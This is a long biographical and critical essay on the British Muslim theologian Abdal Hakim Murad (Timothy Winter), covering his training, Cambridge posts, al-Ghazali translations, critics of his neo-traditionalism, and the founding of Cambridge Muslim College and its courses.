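# Abdal Hakim Murad (Timothy Winter): his career, his thought and his path to the question of AI

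## Education and academic career

Abdal Hakim Murad is an English Muslim theologian who teaches Islamic studies at Cambridge University. He was born Timothy John Winter in London on 15 May 1960 and became a Muslim in 1979 while a student. He has since translated medieval Arabic works on the inner life, founded a college for the further training of British imams and led the project for a new mosque in Cambridge.

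He publishes as both Timothy Winter and Abdal Hakim Murad. "Abdal Hakim" means "servant of the Wise", one of God's names in the Qur'an, and converts to Islam often take a name of this kind. He seems never to have explained in print why he kept both names, but which one appears depends largely on the audience. The Cambridge Faculty of Divinity lists him only as Dr Timothy Winter. On the website of Cambridge Muslim College, which he founded, the page *Shaykh Abdal Hakim Murad* uses his Muslim name with an honorific for a man of religious learning. His book *Travelling Home* (2020), on Islam in Europe, also carries the Muslim name. The division is not strict, since the Muslim Charities Forum's speaker biography, *Sh Abdul Hakim Murad*, credits him under that name with a Cambridge University Press volume, and journalists tend to print both names.

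### Neo-traditionalism, kalam and Sufism

Murad is a leading English voice of neo-traditionalism, a current in modern Islam whose followers look to the classical schools of law, theology and Sufism for answers to modern problems. Islam began in seventh-century Arabia with Muhammad, whom Muslims regard as God's last prophet, and the Qur'an, which they regard as God's speech. Scripture does not answer every question, so over the following centuries scholars developed schools, each with its own method of deriving rulings from the texts. Four schools of law survive among Sunnis, who make up the large majority of Muslims. A neo-traditionalist considering a new medical treatment or kind of loan starts by asking how one of those schools would reason about it.

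Salafis, including the Wahhabi movement of Saudi Arabia, rely directly on the Qur'an and the reports of the Prophet's conduct and set aside much of the later scholarship. Modernists want to revise inherited rulings in light of present-day moral and scientific ideas. Neo-traditionalism is "neo" because the schools were once simply what a Muslim scholar learned, whereas people who follow them today choose them over these alternatives. Murad has sharply criticised the Salafi approach. He argues that Wahhabi teaching gives extremists a theological pretext, and he dismissed the leaders of al-Qaeda as unqualified men who ignored the canons of classical law.

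Kalam is the Islamic discipline of reasoned theology. Its practitioners argue for doctrines from premises that an opponent might grant, rather than only quoting scripture. One famous argument is that whatever begins to exist has a cause, and the world began to exist, so the world has a cause. Further steps are needed to show that this cause is the God of the Qur'an. Kalam also covers harder puzzles, such as how people can be answerable for their acts if God wills everything that happens. Murad follows the Ash'ari school, which goes back to the tenth-century theologian al-Ash'ari and uses such reasoning to defend Sunni belief. He edited *The Cambridge Companion to Classical Islamic Theology* (2008), a standard introduction to the field.

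Sufism is the Islamic tradition of spiritual discipline and inner purification. A person can obey every rule and hold every correct doctrine and still be vain, envious or greedy, and Sufi practice is meant to address such faults. It includes fasting, self-examination and the repeated remembrance of God, usually under a guide. Many Sufis belong to orders whose guides trace their line of teachers back to the Prophet.

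### Westminster, Cambridge and conversion

Murad attended Westminster School, a private school beside Westminster Abbey, in the 1970s. He described those years to Oldfield (2024) in *Converting to Islam and the Pursuit of Meaning with Dr Timothy Winter*, a podcast interview for the think tank Theos. His father was a modernist architect who agreed with Bertrand Russell that religion belonged to the past. The school was also very secular, although the pupils prayed in the Abbey every morning and the chaplain taught them the main Christian doctrines. The doctrine Murad found hard to accept was the Trinity, the teaching that the one God is three persons, which he and his friends thought contradicted arithmetic.

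*The Myth of God Incarnate*, edited by the theologian John Hick, then appeared in the later 1970s. As Murad recalls, it argued that the historical Jesus was a practising Jew who would not have accepted the doctrines that church councils later framed about him. Murad sided with the historical Jesus and became a Unitarian, believing in one God without a Trinity. He never dropped the argument, and the Faculty's list of his publications includes a 2013 chapter titled "The Trinity is Incoherent".

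Winter sat the Cambridge entrance examination in economics, but the prospect of three years of statistics scared him and he changed to Arabic. He now calls his reasons for the change "extraneous" and "materialistic", and Oldfield had heard him speak of making money in the Gulf. He was therefore learning the language of the Qur'an at about the time he was losing interest in the Unitarian chapel in Cambridge, where he seemed to be the only person below retirement age. According to Ahmed's *Shaykh Abdal Hakim Murad Trains A New Generation Of Scholars*, he became a Muslim in 1979, as a nineteen-year-old undergraduate.

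Islam's doctrine was only part of what attracted Murad. His school generation had campaigned against apartheid, and he thought the pacifism of the Gospels was a weak response to tyranny. Muhammad, who took up arms to defend a persecuted community, made more moral sense to him. He also thought that Christianity had harmed people by tying sexuality to original sin, whereas Islam could treat it as sacred. Converting did not feel like a big change to him. Islam honours Jesus as the Messiah, born of a virgin, and Murad calls it probably the closest religion to Christianity.

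*Timothy Winter*, Peck's (2010) profile for *The Independent*, gives a better-known account that traces the conversion to a single moment on a beach in Corsica, where the teenage Murad was struck by human beauty and decided that brain function could not explain it away. Murad told Oldfield that there had been no road-to-Damascus moment, only a slow migration. The two accounts are more compatible than the newspaper's headline suggests. Murad told Peck that the beach first made him "remotely interested in anything beyond the material world", and by his own dates, several years of reading and argument followed before he became a Muslim.

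He completed his Arabic degree at Pembroke College in 1983 with a double first, meaning first-class results in both parts of the course.

### Cairo, Jeddah and London

Ebrahim College's *Bio*, a short notice from an Islamic college in London where Murad has also taught, gives the fullest chronology of the next decade. After Cambridge, he studied in Cairo under traditional teachers at al-Azhar, a mosque and university founded in the tenth century and probably the most prestigious seat of Sunni learning. He then lived for three years in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, where he ran a commercial translation office and kept in close contact with Habib Ahmad Mashhur al-Haddad and other scholars from Hadramaut, a region of Yemen whose religious families have long combined the study of law with Sufism. (These families give the title "Habib" to scholars descended from the Prophet.) Murad returned to England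 in 1989 and studied Turkish and Persian for two years at the University of London. CSaP's *Dr Tim Winter*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, places these studies at the School of Oriental and African Studies.

These languages mattered for Murad's later career. Arabic is enough for the founding texts of Islam, but a historian of the Ottoman Empire, the Turkish state that ruled much of the Muslim world until the First World War, also needs Turkish. Much of the Sufi literature that the Ottomans read was in Persian. Murad has kept up his languages. The day before his talk with Oldfield, he was translating a twelfth-century Middle Turkic poem from Central Asia about the death of the Virgin Mary.

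Murad trained at universities in Cambridge and London and with scholars in Cairo and Jeddah. A university sets a syllabus, examines the student and awards a degree in its own name. It does not require the student to believe the material, and the graduate's later reputation depends on publications that other specialists can check. In the older Islamic system, a student chooses a scholar and reads a particular book with him, often aloud and from cover to cover. If the scholar is satisfied, he may grant an *ijaza*, a personal licence to teach that book. The scholar had his own licence from his own teacher, and the chain runs back, at least in principle, to the book's author. The teacher also judges character, because the student is supposed to learn conduct as well as the text. Al-Azhar awards modern degrees, and its scholars also teach in the old way. Ebrahim College describes Murad's time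 at al-Azhar as study with teachers and does not mention an Azhar degree or list any licences he may hold.

Each kind of training carries weight with some people and little with others. A university appointments committee will treat years with al-Haddad only as useful experience. A doctorate in Islamic studies shows a congregation that someone knows about Islam, but a non-Muslim can earn one, and it gives no right to guide anybody. There is also no Muslim church that could ordain Murad. The introduction to RISSC's *The 500 Most Influential Muslims* (2010) points out that Muslims have no clear hierarchy or organised clergy, so a scholar's authority depends on who taught him and whether people trust him. Murad is one of the few people in Britain with both kinds of training. Another is Haroon Sidat, a fellow trustee of Cambridge Muslim College, who has a doctorate and has completed the *Dars-i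 Nizami*, the traditional syllabus of South Asian seminaries.

Even so, Murad's lineage of Sufi-minded teachers raises his standing mainly among Muslims who already respect such lineages, and a strict Salafi would count it against him.

### The Cambridge posts

Ahmed reports that after returning from the Middle East, Murad preached on a circuit of English mosques and set up a film company that made lectures for Muslim television stations. He then became University Lecturer in Islamic Studies. Ebrahim College dates the appointment to 1996, while the Muslim Charities Forum says he has held the post since 1997. The Faculty's entry gives no date. Ebrahim College is the more reliable source because he has been on its staff and it gives the year of the appointment itself. Both dates would be right if he was appointed late in 1996 and began teaching in 1997.

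His full title is Shaykh Zayed Lecturer in Islamic Studies, named after the first president of the United Arab Emirates. He held it by 2010, when Peck met him, and in July 2026 the Faculty still listed him under it as a supervisor who takes doctoral students. A lectureship in Britain is normally a permanent teaching and research post below the rank of professor, though some profiles, including Ahmed's, call him a professor at Cambridge.

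The professorship was at Cambridge Muslim College, which is independent of the university. An older staff list from the college gave his titles as Aziz Foundation Professor in Islamic Studies and Dean; the Aziz Foundation is a British charity. The Berkley Center's *Abdal Hakim Murad*, an undated profile from Georgetown University, gives both titles too, and the Centre for Science and Policy still calls him dean. In November 2026, however, the college listed him as founder and chair of its board of trustees, without mentioning the professorship or the deanship. The college is the authority on its own posts, so both titles are best treated as past ones.

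The same entry lists him as the current Director of Studies in Theology at Wolfson College, one of the university's colleges. A director of studies arranges the teaching of a college's students in one subject and monitors their progress. The Muslim Charities Forum says he is also a fellow there.

The Faculty gives his research interests as Muslim-Christian relations and "Sufism and the development of the Ottoman learned institution". The learned institution was the empire's official hierarchy of judges and teachers. Most of the publications the Faculty lists concern Muslim-Christian relations. They include articles on whether Islam supersedes other faiths (1999) and on new convergences between Jesus and Muhammad (2009), and chapters on the problem of evil (2017) and on a Qur'anic verse that calls the animals "nations like yourselves" (2019). He also directed the Sunna Project, which publishes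 scholarly editions of the main Sunni collections of hadith, the reports of what the Prophet said and did. In 2007 he signed *A Common Word*, an open letter from Muslim scholars to Christian leaders.

### The doctorate

Biographies of Murad disagree most about his doctorate. Ebrahim College describes him as a doctoral student at Oxford since 1992, studying religious life in the early Ottoman Empire. Ahmed (2017), in *Muslim Converts*, also lists Oxford among his universities. Cambridge Muslim College lists only Cambridge, al-Azhar and London, while the Muslim Charities Forum lists Cambridge, Amsterdam and al-Azhar.

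The Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam awarded Murad a PhD in 2015 for a dissertation entitled "An assessment of Islamic-Christian dichotomies in the light of Scriptural Reasoning". None of these biographies lists an Oxford doctorate. The most likely explanation is that he began one on the Ottomans, did not finish it, and much later took a degree elsewhere on another subject. Peck's 2010 profile lends this a little support, because Peck calls him "Mr Winter" but gives another British Muslim on the list of influential figures the title "Dr". If this explanation is right, he taught at Cambridge for nearly twenty years before receiving a doctorate, on the strength of his languages, translations and published work.

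Murad's dissertation grew out of his earlier work on Scriptural Reasoning, a practice in which Jews, Christians and Muslims read short passages of one another's scriptures together and discuss them without trying to reach agreement. He had written about the Muslim side of the practice in the journal *Modern Theology* in 2006. The dissertation's argument is not publicly available because the text is under embargo until 2050. In his talk with Oldfield, Murad said that Christians often picture Islam as a religion of the letter and their own as one of the spirit. He thinks this picture is wrong about both Muslims and Jews, since both have a large literature of love for God.

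### Prizes and rankings

Cambridge gave Murad its Pilkington Prize for teaching in 2003. In 2007 he won the King Abdullah I Prize for Islamic Thought for *Bombing without Moonlight*, a short study of the origins of suicide terrorism. He has also spoken on *Thought for the Day*, the brief religious talk in the BBC's morning radio news programme.

He also appears regularly in *The Muslim 500*, an annual list of influential Muslims from the Royal Islamic Strategic Studies Centre in Jordan. The 2010 edition ranked him between 51st and 60th, ahead of the presidents of Iran and Egypt and higher than anyone else from Britain. When Peck asked him whether he was Britain's most influential Muslim, he replied, "I think that's very unlikely," and added that most people in the street had never heard of him. He has since climbed to 44th in the 2023 edition, according to Islam Channel's *The Muslim 500*,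 and to 35th in the 2026 edition, as the channel later reported. That is no longer the latest edition, since Daoudi (2026) reported in *King Mohammed VI Among 50 Most Influential Muslim Figures Worldwide* that the 2027 edition came out in November 2026. The rankings reflect the judgement of one centre, whose parent institute also issued *A Common Word*, and are a better guide to his standing among scholars and institutions than to his following in British mosques.

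## Translations of al-Ghazali and the theology behind them

In 1989, the year Murad returned to England, the Islamic Texts Society in Cambridge published his translation of one part of the *Ihya*, the main work of the theologian and Sufi Abu Hamid al-Ghazali. A second volume followed in 1995. Much of what Murad has since said about modern life draws on the account of human nature in those two books.

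Al-Ghazali came from Tus, in north-eastern Iran, and in his early thirties he held the leading professorship of law in Baghdad. In 1095 he broke down. He wrote in his autobiography that he had examined his motives for teaching and found a wish for fame, and that for a time he could not speak in front of his students. He gave up the post and wrote the *Ihya* during about a decade as a wandering and often secluded Sufi. He died in Tus in 1111.

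The full title means "The Revival of the Religious Sciences". Ghazali thought the scholars of his day had turned religious learning into a career in legal argument and forgotten that it should prepare people for the next life. The work has forty books in four sets of ten, which cover worship, daily life (including meals, marriage and trade), the traits that ruin a soul and the traits that save it.

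### The two volumes

*The Remembrance of Death and the Afterlife* (1989) contains Book 40, the last of the *Ihya*. Ghazali begins with how to think about death, how the Prophet and the early caliphs died, and what happens to the dead in their graves. He then follows the soul through resurrection and judgement to hell or paradise, where the highest reward is to see God. *Disciplining the Soul and Breaking the Two Desires* (1995) contains Books 22 and 23, from the set on ruinous traits. Book 22 explains what character is and how to change it, and Book 23 applies the method to the desires for food and sex.

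Murad's introduction and notes to the 1995 volume show how much Ghazali owed to Greek ethics as well as to the Qur'an and earlier Sufis. Ghazali's division of the soul goes back to Plato and his idea of virtue as a mean to Aristotle. Both reached him through Muslim philosophers who wrote in Arabic, such as Miskawayh. This matters for neo-traditionalism because the scholars Murad wants to follow were themselves willing to borrow from outsiders. Ghazali usually quotes hadith without giving a source, and Murad's notes trace them. Medieval critics complained that many of these hadith were unreliable, so the references help readers who want to check.

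Murad's *Cambridge Companion to Classical Islamic Theology* also treats theology broadly, with chapters on worship, law, Sufism and the afterlife as well as on God's attributes and creation, the usual subjects of kalam.

### How character works

The nafs is the self or ego. Ghazali uses the word both for the seat of anger and appetite and for a person's real self, which he also calls the heart or the spirit (*ruh*). When he writes of disciplining the nafs, he means the first sense. Other Muslim writers distinguish the nafs from the ruh differently.

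Al-Ghazali defines a trait of character as a settled state of the soul from which acts come easily, without deliberation. The trait is good if the acts are praiseworthy according to reason and revealed law. Someone who gives away money once on a whim has no settled state, and someone who gives only after a long inner struggle does not give easily, so neither is yet generous. Character also differs from behaviour, since a generous man may have nothing to give and a miser may give to impress his neighbours.

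Ghazali wants reason to direct anger and appetite rather than eliminate them, because without appetite people would starve, and without anger they would not defend themselves. He compares anger to a hunting dog and appetite to the hunter's horse, both useful once they obey. Each has a good condition between two bad ones. Anger in the right measure is courage, while too much makes a person reckless and too little makes him a coward. Generosity lies between miserliness and waste in the same way.

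Some people in Ghazali's time held that character is as fixed as height. He replied that advice and preaching would then be pointless, and that people can tame even horses and hawks. A gardener can grow a date stone into a palm tree, but not into an apple tree. Similarly, training can change what a person does with his appetites but cannot remove them, and some people need much more training than others.

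The training corrects a fault by practising its opposite. Ghazali took the principle from the medicine of his day, in which doctors treated hot illnesses with cooling remedies. He tells of a man who wanted to become patient and paid someone to insult him in public, and of another who feared he was a coward and went to sea in winter. Each act leaves a trace in the soul that makes the next act a little easier, and after enough repetitions the person has a new trait. A calligrapher learns the same way, by copying a good hand with great effort until he can write well without thinking.

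A miser cannot become generous simply by deciding to, so he starts by handing over a coin. This hurts at first, but the pain lessens as he repeats it with larger sums. Ghazali's test of success is pleasure, so the man is still a miser while he gives reluctantly and becomes generous when he enjoys it. He may even start by giving for applause and deal with his vanity later, which Ghazali compares to washing out blood with urine and then the urine with water. If the man finds that he likes giving money to people who should not have it, he has gone too far and become a spendthrift, and must practise holding back. He is cured when he finds it equally easy to keep money or give it away, as the case requires.

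Practice might change the miser's behaviour but not his feelings, so that he gives every week for years and resents it every time. Ghazali answers that habit can make people love almost anything. Gamblers go on loving the game that has ruined them, and pigeon-keepers happily stand all day in the hot sun watching their birds. These examples are weaker than he thinks, because the gambler probably liked the game from the start, while the miser never liked giving.

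Ghazali has a better answer in his idea of the fitra, the original disposition that, in Islamic teaching, God gives every human being. He thinks the heart wants wisdom and the love of God as naturally as the body wants food, and that a vice is like a sick person's craving for clay. Training therefore restores a healthy appetite. A reader who doubts that people have this disposition has much less reason to expect the miser to end up happy.

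### Why remembering death corrects desire

People who desire money and status usually assume they have a long time left to enjoy them. Ghazali calls this assumption "long hope" and thinks it lets people put off changing. A young man says he will repent when he is older. When he is older, he says he will repent once he has finished building his house. Ghazali tells him to count the old men in his town. They are fewer than a tenth of the population, because most people die before they get old.

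A vague awareness of death has little effect, so Ghazali recommends that the reader think of friends of his own age who have died, recall their faces and their plans, and picture what is now happening to their bodies. How well this works depends on the person. A man absorbed in the world only resents death more when he thinks of it. The thought strengthens a penitent's resolve, and someone who already loves God looks forward to death as a meeting with Him.

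Ghazali's argument needs an afterlife, because someone who expects to die soon might otherwise decide to enjoy himself while he can. In Ghazali's view, the spirit loses the use of the body at death but survives and goes on loving whatever it loved before. A man who loved only his money has lost everything he cared about and still wants it, so he is better off loosening the attachment now.

### Ghazali's ethics in *Travelling Home*

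Murad's *Travelling Home* (2020) applies this way of thinking to Muslims in Europe. He holds that some Muslims have lost their trust in God's wisdom and meet hostility with hatred, fear or despair. Tumin (2022) reviews the book's eleven chapters in the Turkish journal *Ilahiyat Studies*. Murad proposes replacing the word "Islamophobia" with "Lahabism", after the Prophet's uncle Abu Lahab, who hated Islam. He regards such hatred as a spiritual condition that argument alone will not cure, and he wants Muslims to turn from "complainants" into "therapists". He relies mainly on Qur'an 41:34, which tells believers to push back evil with something better ("more beautiful" in his translation), and he cites three classical commentators to support his reading.

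The advice is close to Ghazali's training by opposites. The injured person acts against his own anger, which should change him and may change his opponent. In a chapter on good and bad anger, Murad adds that a believer should not become an unfeeling Stoic or "Vulcan". He should use his emotions as God wishes, much as Ghazali's hunter uses his dog. Murad also criticises *tanfir*, the habit of driving people away from religion, and describes the Muslim who does it as frightened, envious and mistaking narrowness for piety.

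In *Travelling Home Tea Over Books*, a discussion held on 11 September 2021, Murad explained the book's argument about belonging. It is based on the story of Ishmael, Abraham's firstborn, who loses his inheritance to Isaac in Genesis and leaves for the desert with his mother Hagar. Muslims regard the pair as founding figures of their religion. Murad takes the story as a sign that God tends to work with outcasts, and points out that Ishmael, unlike Odysseus, never goes home but finds a sanctuary in a new place. He combines this with a hadith in which the Prophet says that the whole earth has been made a mosque for him. Murad concludes that Europe is already a mosque, and that a Muslim who touches its soil with his forehead in prayer belongs there more than an atheist does.

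Murad's favourite example is Abdullah Quilliam, a Victorian convert who wrote about half his poems on the Prophet and the Ottoman wars and the rest on the hills and gorse bushes of the Isle of Man. Quilliam's example shows that a British Muslim can be deeply attached to a British place, but not that Muslims belong in Europe more than atheists do. That follows only if prayer is what makes someone belong. Atheists will not accept that premise, and asserting it seems unlikely to attract them.

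The book also makes a practical economic proposal about zakat, the yearly alms payment that Islam requires, normally 2.5 per cent of a person's savings. Murad cites a Muslim Council of Britain figure of more than 10,000 Muslim millionaires in the country and reckons they would owe £250 million a year. That is what 10,000 people would owe if each had exactly £1 million and paid zakat on all of it. The true figure could be much lower, because zakat is not due on a person's own home, or higher, because some millionaires have far more than £1 million.

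### Modern life and the fitra

Murad gave his most direct account of modern unhappiness in *Is Modernity Destroying the Human Mind*, an interview on The Thinking Muslim podcast. He thinks greed is old, since a person could eat too many berries a hundred thousand years ago. In his view, companies now make a great deal of money by provoking envy and anxiety about status, and people have lost what used to hold their appetites in check. They no longer share a belief in an unseen order and a life after death, and they live in cities where they can walk for miles without seeing a living thing. He mentioned a student whose mood lifted when a fox ran past his study window, and called the underlying complaint "nature deficit disorder", a term the American writer Richard Louv made popular.

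The interviewer took the fitra to mean acknowledging God, which Murad thought too narrow. He cited the story in which an angel offers the Prophet wine or milk and, when he chooses the milk, tells him that he has been guided to the fitra. Milk comes straight from nature, whereas wine is fermented grape juice. Murad concluded that the fitra has more to do with a natural way of living than with doctrine. He is stretching the term, since classical scholars more often explained it as a readiness to know God, or as Islam itself.

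Here Murad puts much more of the blame on surroundings than Ghazali does. For Ghazali, the trouble starts in the nafs, and a man can be a miser in a village as easily as in Baghdad. The two views are compatible, because an environment full of advertising can feed appetites that people already have. They suggest different remedies, however, since self-discipline does not change surroundings such as a housing estate with no forest nearby.

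Murad's empirical case is weaker than his theology. He said that antidepressant prescriptions in England and Wales had doubled, but prescriptions also rise when more people seek help or stay on the drugs for longer. He also suggested that the brain functions best in conditions like those of hunter-gatherers in the Upper Palaeolithic, which ended about 12,000 years ago. People have lived in many other ways since then, including by herding, which supplies the milk in the story. He is more careful in places. He told the interviewer that many of his students are resilient, and he said he did not know how far the brain can adapt to modern conditions.

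Murad finds an unexpected ally in Theodor Adorno, of the Marxist Frankfurt School, who thought that modern society alienates people from themselves. Murad called him "islamically quite interesting", and sees this secular pessimism as parallel to the traditional Muslim belief that each generation after the Prophet's is worse than the last. A belief in decline can make a critic too ready to accept bad news. In this interview Murad said little about modernity's benefits, though he conceded that it was meant to protect people from epidemics and toothache.

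### *Piper at the Gates*

In 2026 Cambridge Muslim College's press published Murad's *Piper at the Gates: A Theology of the Embodied Muslim Subject*. The book seems to have no substantial reviews so far, and a table of contents and a recording of a launch talk are both hard to find. The subtitle suggests a book about the body, which would fit with his interest in hunger, sex and the fitra. The title echoes "The Piper at the Gates of Dawn", the chapter of Kenneth Grahame's *The Wind in the Willows* in which two animals meet the nature god Pan. The allusion would suit Murad, who thinks people need wild nature to sense the sacred, but this is only a guess about the book's argument.

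### Critics of his neo-traditionalism

Writing from the standpoint of progressive Islam, Duderija argues in *Neo-Traditionalist Islam* (2025) that neo-traditionalism is itself a modern product. Following the historian Mark Sedgwick, he argues that engagement with modernity has profoundly shaped the movement, even though its members call it simply "traditional Islam". *Modern Islamic Authority and Social Change, Volume 2*, which includes Christopher Pooya Razavian's chapter *The Neo-Traditionalism of Tim Winter* (2018), also presents Murad's neo-traditionalism as something new. Its case studies cover six new scholarly "platforms" that attract young Western Muslims, including Murad's.

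The point is right, since Ghazali's readers had never heard of nature deficit disorder, but it is not a serious objection to Murad. A method of training character can be old and sound even if people now choose it for modern reasons.

Walaa Quisay has made a more damaging criticism. For her Oxford thesis, *Neo-traditionalism in the West* (2019), she studied Murad and two American teachers, Hamza Yusuf and Umar Faruq Abd-Allah (who wrote the chapter on law in Murad's *Cambridge Companion*). She interviewed young Muslims who had attended religious retreats taught by teachers like them. The retreats are often isolated from ordinary life and full of traditional symbols, and students there learn to see the modern world as a story of spiritual decline. Quisay found that this critique of modernity also reaffirms authority and stability, and that it affects what the teachers say about dissent, race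 and gender. The book that followed, *Neo-traditionalism in Islam in the West* (2023), also covers political quietism, the view that believers should generally avoid confronting their rulers. According to New Books Network's summary of an interview with Quisay, the "tradition" these men preach does not always match the Muslim societies they attribute it to.

Ghazali's ethics can lend itself to quietism. If the main trouble is in the nafs, a person with a political grievance can be told to work on himself first. The New Arab reports, in a feature on Quisay's book, that neo-traditionalist scholars present worldly troubles, including authoritarian government, as a distraction from the afterlife. Tumin has a related worry about *Travelling Home*. He asks whether people without food or medicine can be expected to answer evil with love, and whether it would be chivalrous of them to keep quiet.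 He also thinks the book is centred on Europe, if not on Britain alone.

Murad does not appear to have replied to Quisay or Tumin in print, but he had partly addressed the problem in the 2021 discussion. Asked whether Muslims should embrace being outcasts, he said that they should not make a cult of weakness and should try to remedy "structural" as well as spiritual inequalities. He also spoke of a "liberation theology" for Muslims in the West. These remarks show that he was not telling the poor to enjoy their poverty, but he did not address the harder part of the charge there, which is what the poor may do against a government that keeps them poor.

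Not every Muslim reader shares these doubts. *Traditional Islam, Ideology, Immigrant Muslims, and Grievance Culture*, a review on the American Muslim website MuslimMatters, introduces *Travelling Home* as an "important contribution" to Islamic thought in Europe.

The most heated dispute concerns Julius Evola, an Italian writer who believed in caste, despised democracy and supplied Mussolini's Italy with a theory of race. He is still popular on the far right. In *Ride the Tiger* (1961), he argued that nobody can stop the modern world, so a person who rejects it must hold on, like someone riding a tiger, until it tires. Murad borrowed the image for a lecture, "Riding the Tiger of Modernity", which he gave at a Cambridge Muslim College retreat in 2016, according to The American Minvra's post of the same name (2019). Traversing Tradition's summary of the lecture (2019) reports that Murad called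 Evola a "prophetic yet tragic figure". Murad thought that Evola foresaw much of what was wrong with modernity, but that fascist ideas tainted his work and that he neglected Islam, which Murad calls Europe's "third heritage". Murad also argued that liberal tolerance is mostly superficial, because liberals accept older traditions like Islam only once those traditions have stopped challenging them.

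Some of those who object to Murad's handling of the far right know him well. One of them, a white convert who studied under both Murad and Yusuf, writes in an essay published by the Islamic Human Rights Commission that white converts are not immune to a "placatory ethos" among Western Muslims. The essay then examines how the two men approach white ethno-nationalism. Murad gave his answer on Evola in the lecture itself, where he kept the diagnosis but rejected the racism.

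Evola's diagnosis of modernity probably cannot be cleanly separated from his belief in caste, since he hated modernity largely because it had levelled the hierarchies he admired. Murad does not need Evola for his own complaint, that people have lost worship, nature and any check on their appetites. He could draw most of it from Ghazali and much of the rest from Adorno, who fled the Nazis.

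## Founding Cambridge Muslim College and Cambridge Central Mosque

Murad founded the college because many imams in Britain had a long religious education but little preparation for the country they worked in. He began work on it in 2002. In 2008 he began work on the mosque, because the Muslims of Cambridge had run out of room to pray.

### What the seminaries left out

Most British Muslim seminaries follow South Asian models, and many teach a version of the Dars-i Nizami. A student typically spends six years or more on Arabic grammar, law, hadith and Qur'anic commentary, and leaves with the title *alim*, or scholar. He can explain what a medieval jurist wrote about sales or inheritance, but his congregation may ask about a student loan, a daughter's depression or a dying parent on a ventilator. To answer well, he needs to know how British banks and hospitals work. If he becomes a prison or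 hospital chaplain, he will also have to work alongside Anglican clergy.

Murad told Ahmed that imams learn from outdated curricula, which leaves "a hiatus" between what they preach and what people need. He worried that young Muslims felt bullied and misrepresented and that their imams had little useful to tell them. He did not think extremism in the mosques was the problem, since he believed people become radicalised through the internet and other private channels.

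### From an idea to a campus

In 2002 Murad agreed with Tijani Gahbiche and Yusuf Islam, the singer formerly known as Cat Stevens, to set up a centre of Islamic learning in Cambridge. Fundraising and consultation took seven years. Those who gave advice included Alison Richard, then vice-chancellor of the University of Cambridge, and Zaid Shakir, a founder of Zaytuna College in California. Cambridge Muslim College opened in 2009 and taught a handful of students in its first year at the Margaret Beaufort Institute, a Catholic centre for theology.

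In 2011 the college bought its present site on St Paul's Road for £3.1 million. The main building is a vicarage that George Gilbert Scott designed in 1847, and the almshouses beside it hold the Arabic library. Full-time students have to live in Cambridge, which is expensive, so the college has also been buying houses. According to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 August 2025* (2025), a rented room costs the college about nine times as much as a room in a house it owns. It now owns three student houses and rents two. The college's newsletter, *Unity* (2018), reports that a supporter funded an earlier purchase with an interest-free loan. An ordinary mortgage would have been awkward for a college that teaches Islamic law, which forbids interest.

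### The diploma

Cambridge Muslim College's first course was the one-year Diploma in Contextual Islamic Studies and Leadership. The college designed it for people who already had "a significant training in the Islamic Sciences", and it concentrated on subjects they had missed. Students learned about the history of the British state, its legal systems and other religions, and read English literature from *Beowulf* to Shakespeare. They also attended an audience with the Pope at the Vatican.

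In the mid-2010s about 20 people took the diploma each year. Twelve graduated in 2018, five of them women. According to the newsletter, some had previously studied at Deobandi seminaries, such as those at Bury and at Saharanpur in India, and others at Barelvi ones in Bradford and Retford. Deobandis and Barelvis are Sunni movements from South Asia that have quarrelled for more than a century, largely over devotion to the Prophet and to saints. Their graduates rarely train together, so a year of shared classes may have been as valuable to them as the syllabus.

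The diploma then stopped for five years. The British Accreditation Council (2023), which inspects independent colleges, found on a visit in January 2023 that the course had last recruited students in 2018. It renewed the college's accreditation for the full four years but criticised the diploma's publicity for not making clear that the college itself awarded the qualification, or at what level.

Students returned in September 2023, after Cambridge Muslim College had revised the curriculum. The college has announced that from the 2025–26 academic year, graduates receive a Certificate of Higher Education from the Open University. This deals with the inspectors' complaint. The course now has five modules and is worth 120 credits. Twenty of these credits come from a work placement, mainly in chaplaincy, for which students visit patients at Addenbrooke's Hospital under supervision.

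The certificate is a Level 4 qualification, equivalent to the first year of a degree. This is modest for someone who has already spent six years in a seminary, but British universities and employers understand it, and many of them do not know how to assess an *alim*'s training.

### The degree

Accounts of the BA in Islamic Studies date its launch to either 2016 or 2017. British Muslim Magazine's *Support the Future of Muslim Scholarship* (2017) gives 2016 and adds that the degree still needed an outside university to validate it. Both dates make sense because the first students spent a preparatory year learning Arabic at the Qasid Institute in Jordan before starting the degree in Cambridge in 2017. The Open University validates the degree, which means the college teaches the course, while the university approves it, monitors its standards and awards the degree.

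About half the modules cover what a seminary would teach. In law, students read a classical text on ritual, commerce, the family and crime from the Hanafi school, one of the four Sunni schools of law. In kalam, or Islamic theology, they read an early creed and then a full manual, both in Arabic, and study how the rival schools developed. They learn logic in the first year and apply it later in a module on the classical rules of debate. Another module covers Sufism and ethics, including al-Ghazali.

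The rest of the course covers sociology, anthropology, Western philosophy, the philosophy of science, world religions and Muslim life in Britain. Students are meant to connect the two halves of the course. Students of law, for example, have to ask how a medieval ruling applies in a modern Western society, and everyone carries out a research project in the third year. Cambridge Muslim College expects about 24 hours of classes a week and up to 20 more of private study, a far heavier workload than that of most British humanities degrees.

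Applicants need three B grades at A-level and must pass a test in classical Arabic. Those who fail the test can take a preparatory year, which the college itself now teaches. The college admits BA students only every other year, so numbers are small. In January 2023 the inspectors counted 26 students on the degree and 29 on a part-time online diploma in Islamic psychology, which starts from a Qur'anic account of the self. Most of the full-time students were men, and most of the part-time students were women. The college's latest accounts record 31 students on the psychology course, which is now a postgraduate certificate.

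The newsletter reports that everyone in the first BA group passed the first year with a first or an upper second, and that external examiners compared their work to that of Oxford and Cambridge undergraduates. This is the college's own account of one small group. One BA graduate, the general practitioner Saad Ismail, joined the board of trustees in March 2026.

The degree serves a slightly different purpose from the diploma. Cambridge Muslim College's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 August 2023* (2023) records that many of that year's graduates were going on to further academic study, while others were looking for ways to serve their local communities. The college can reasonably call that a success, but the problem Murad described to Ahmed was in the mosques, and the diploma was the course aimed at working imams. During the five years when the diploma had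 no intake, the college was mainly training scholars.

### Whether it imposes a creed

Unlike most seminaries, Cambridge Muslim College does not belong to a single religious movement or train students from the beginning in one movement's teaching. The Open University's *Cambridge Muslim College* describes it as "independent of any political or sectarian affiliation", and the published entry requirements for the BA include references and exam grades but no statement of belief.

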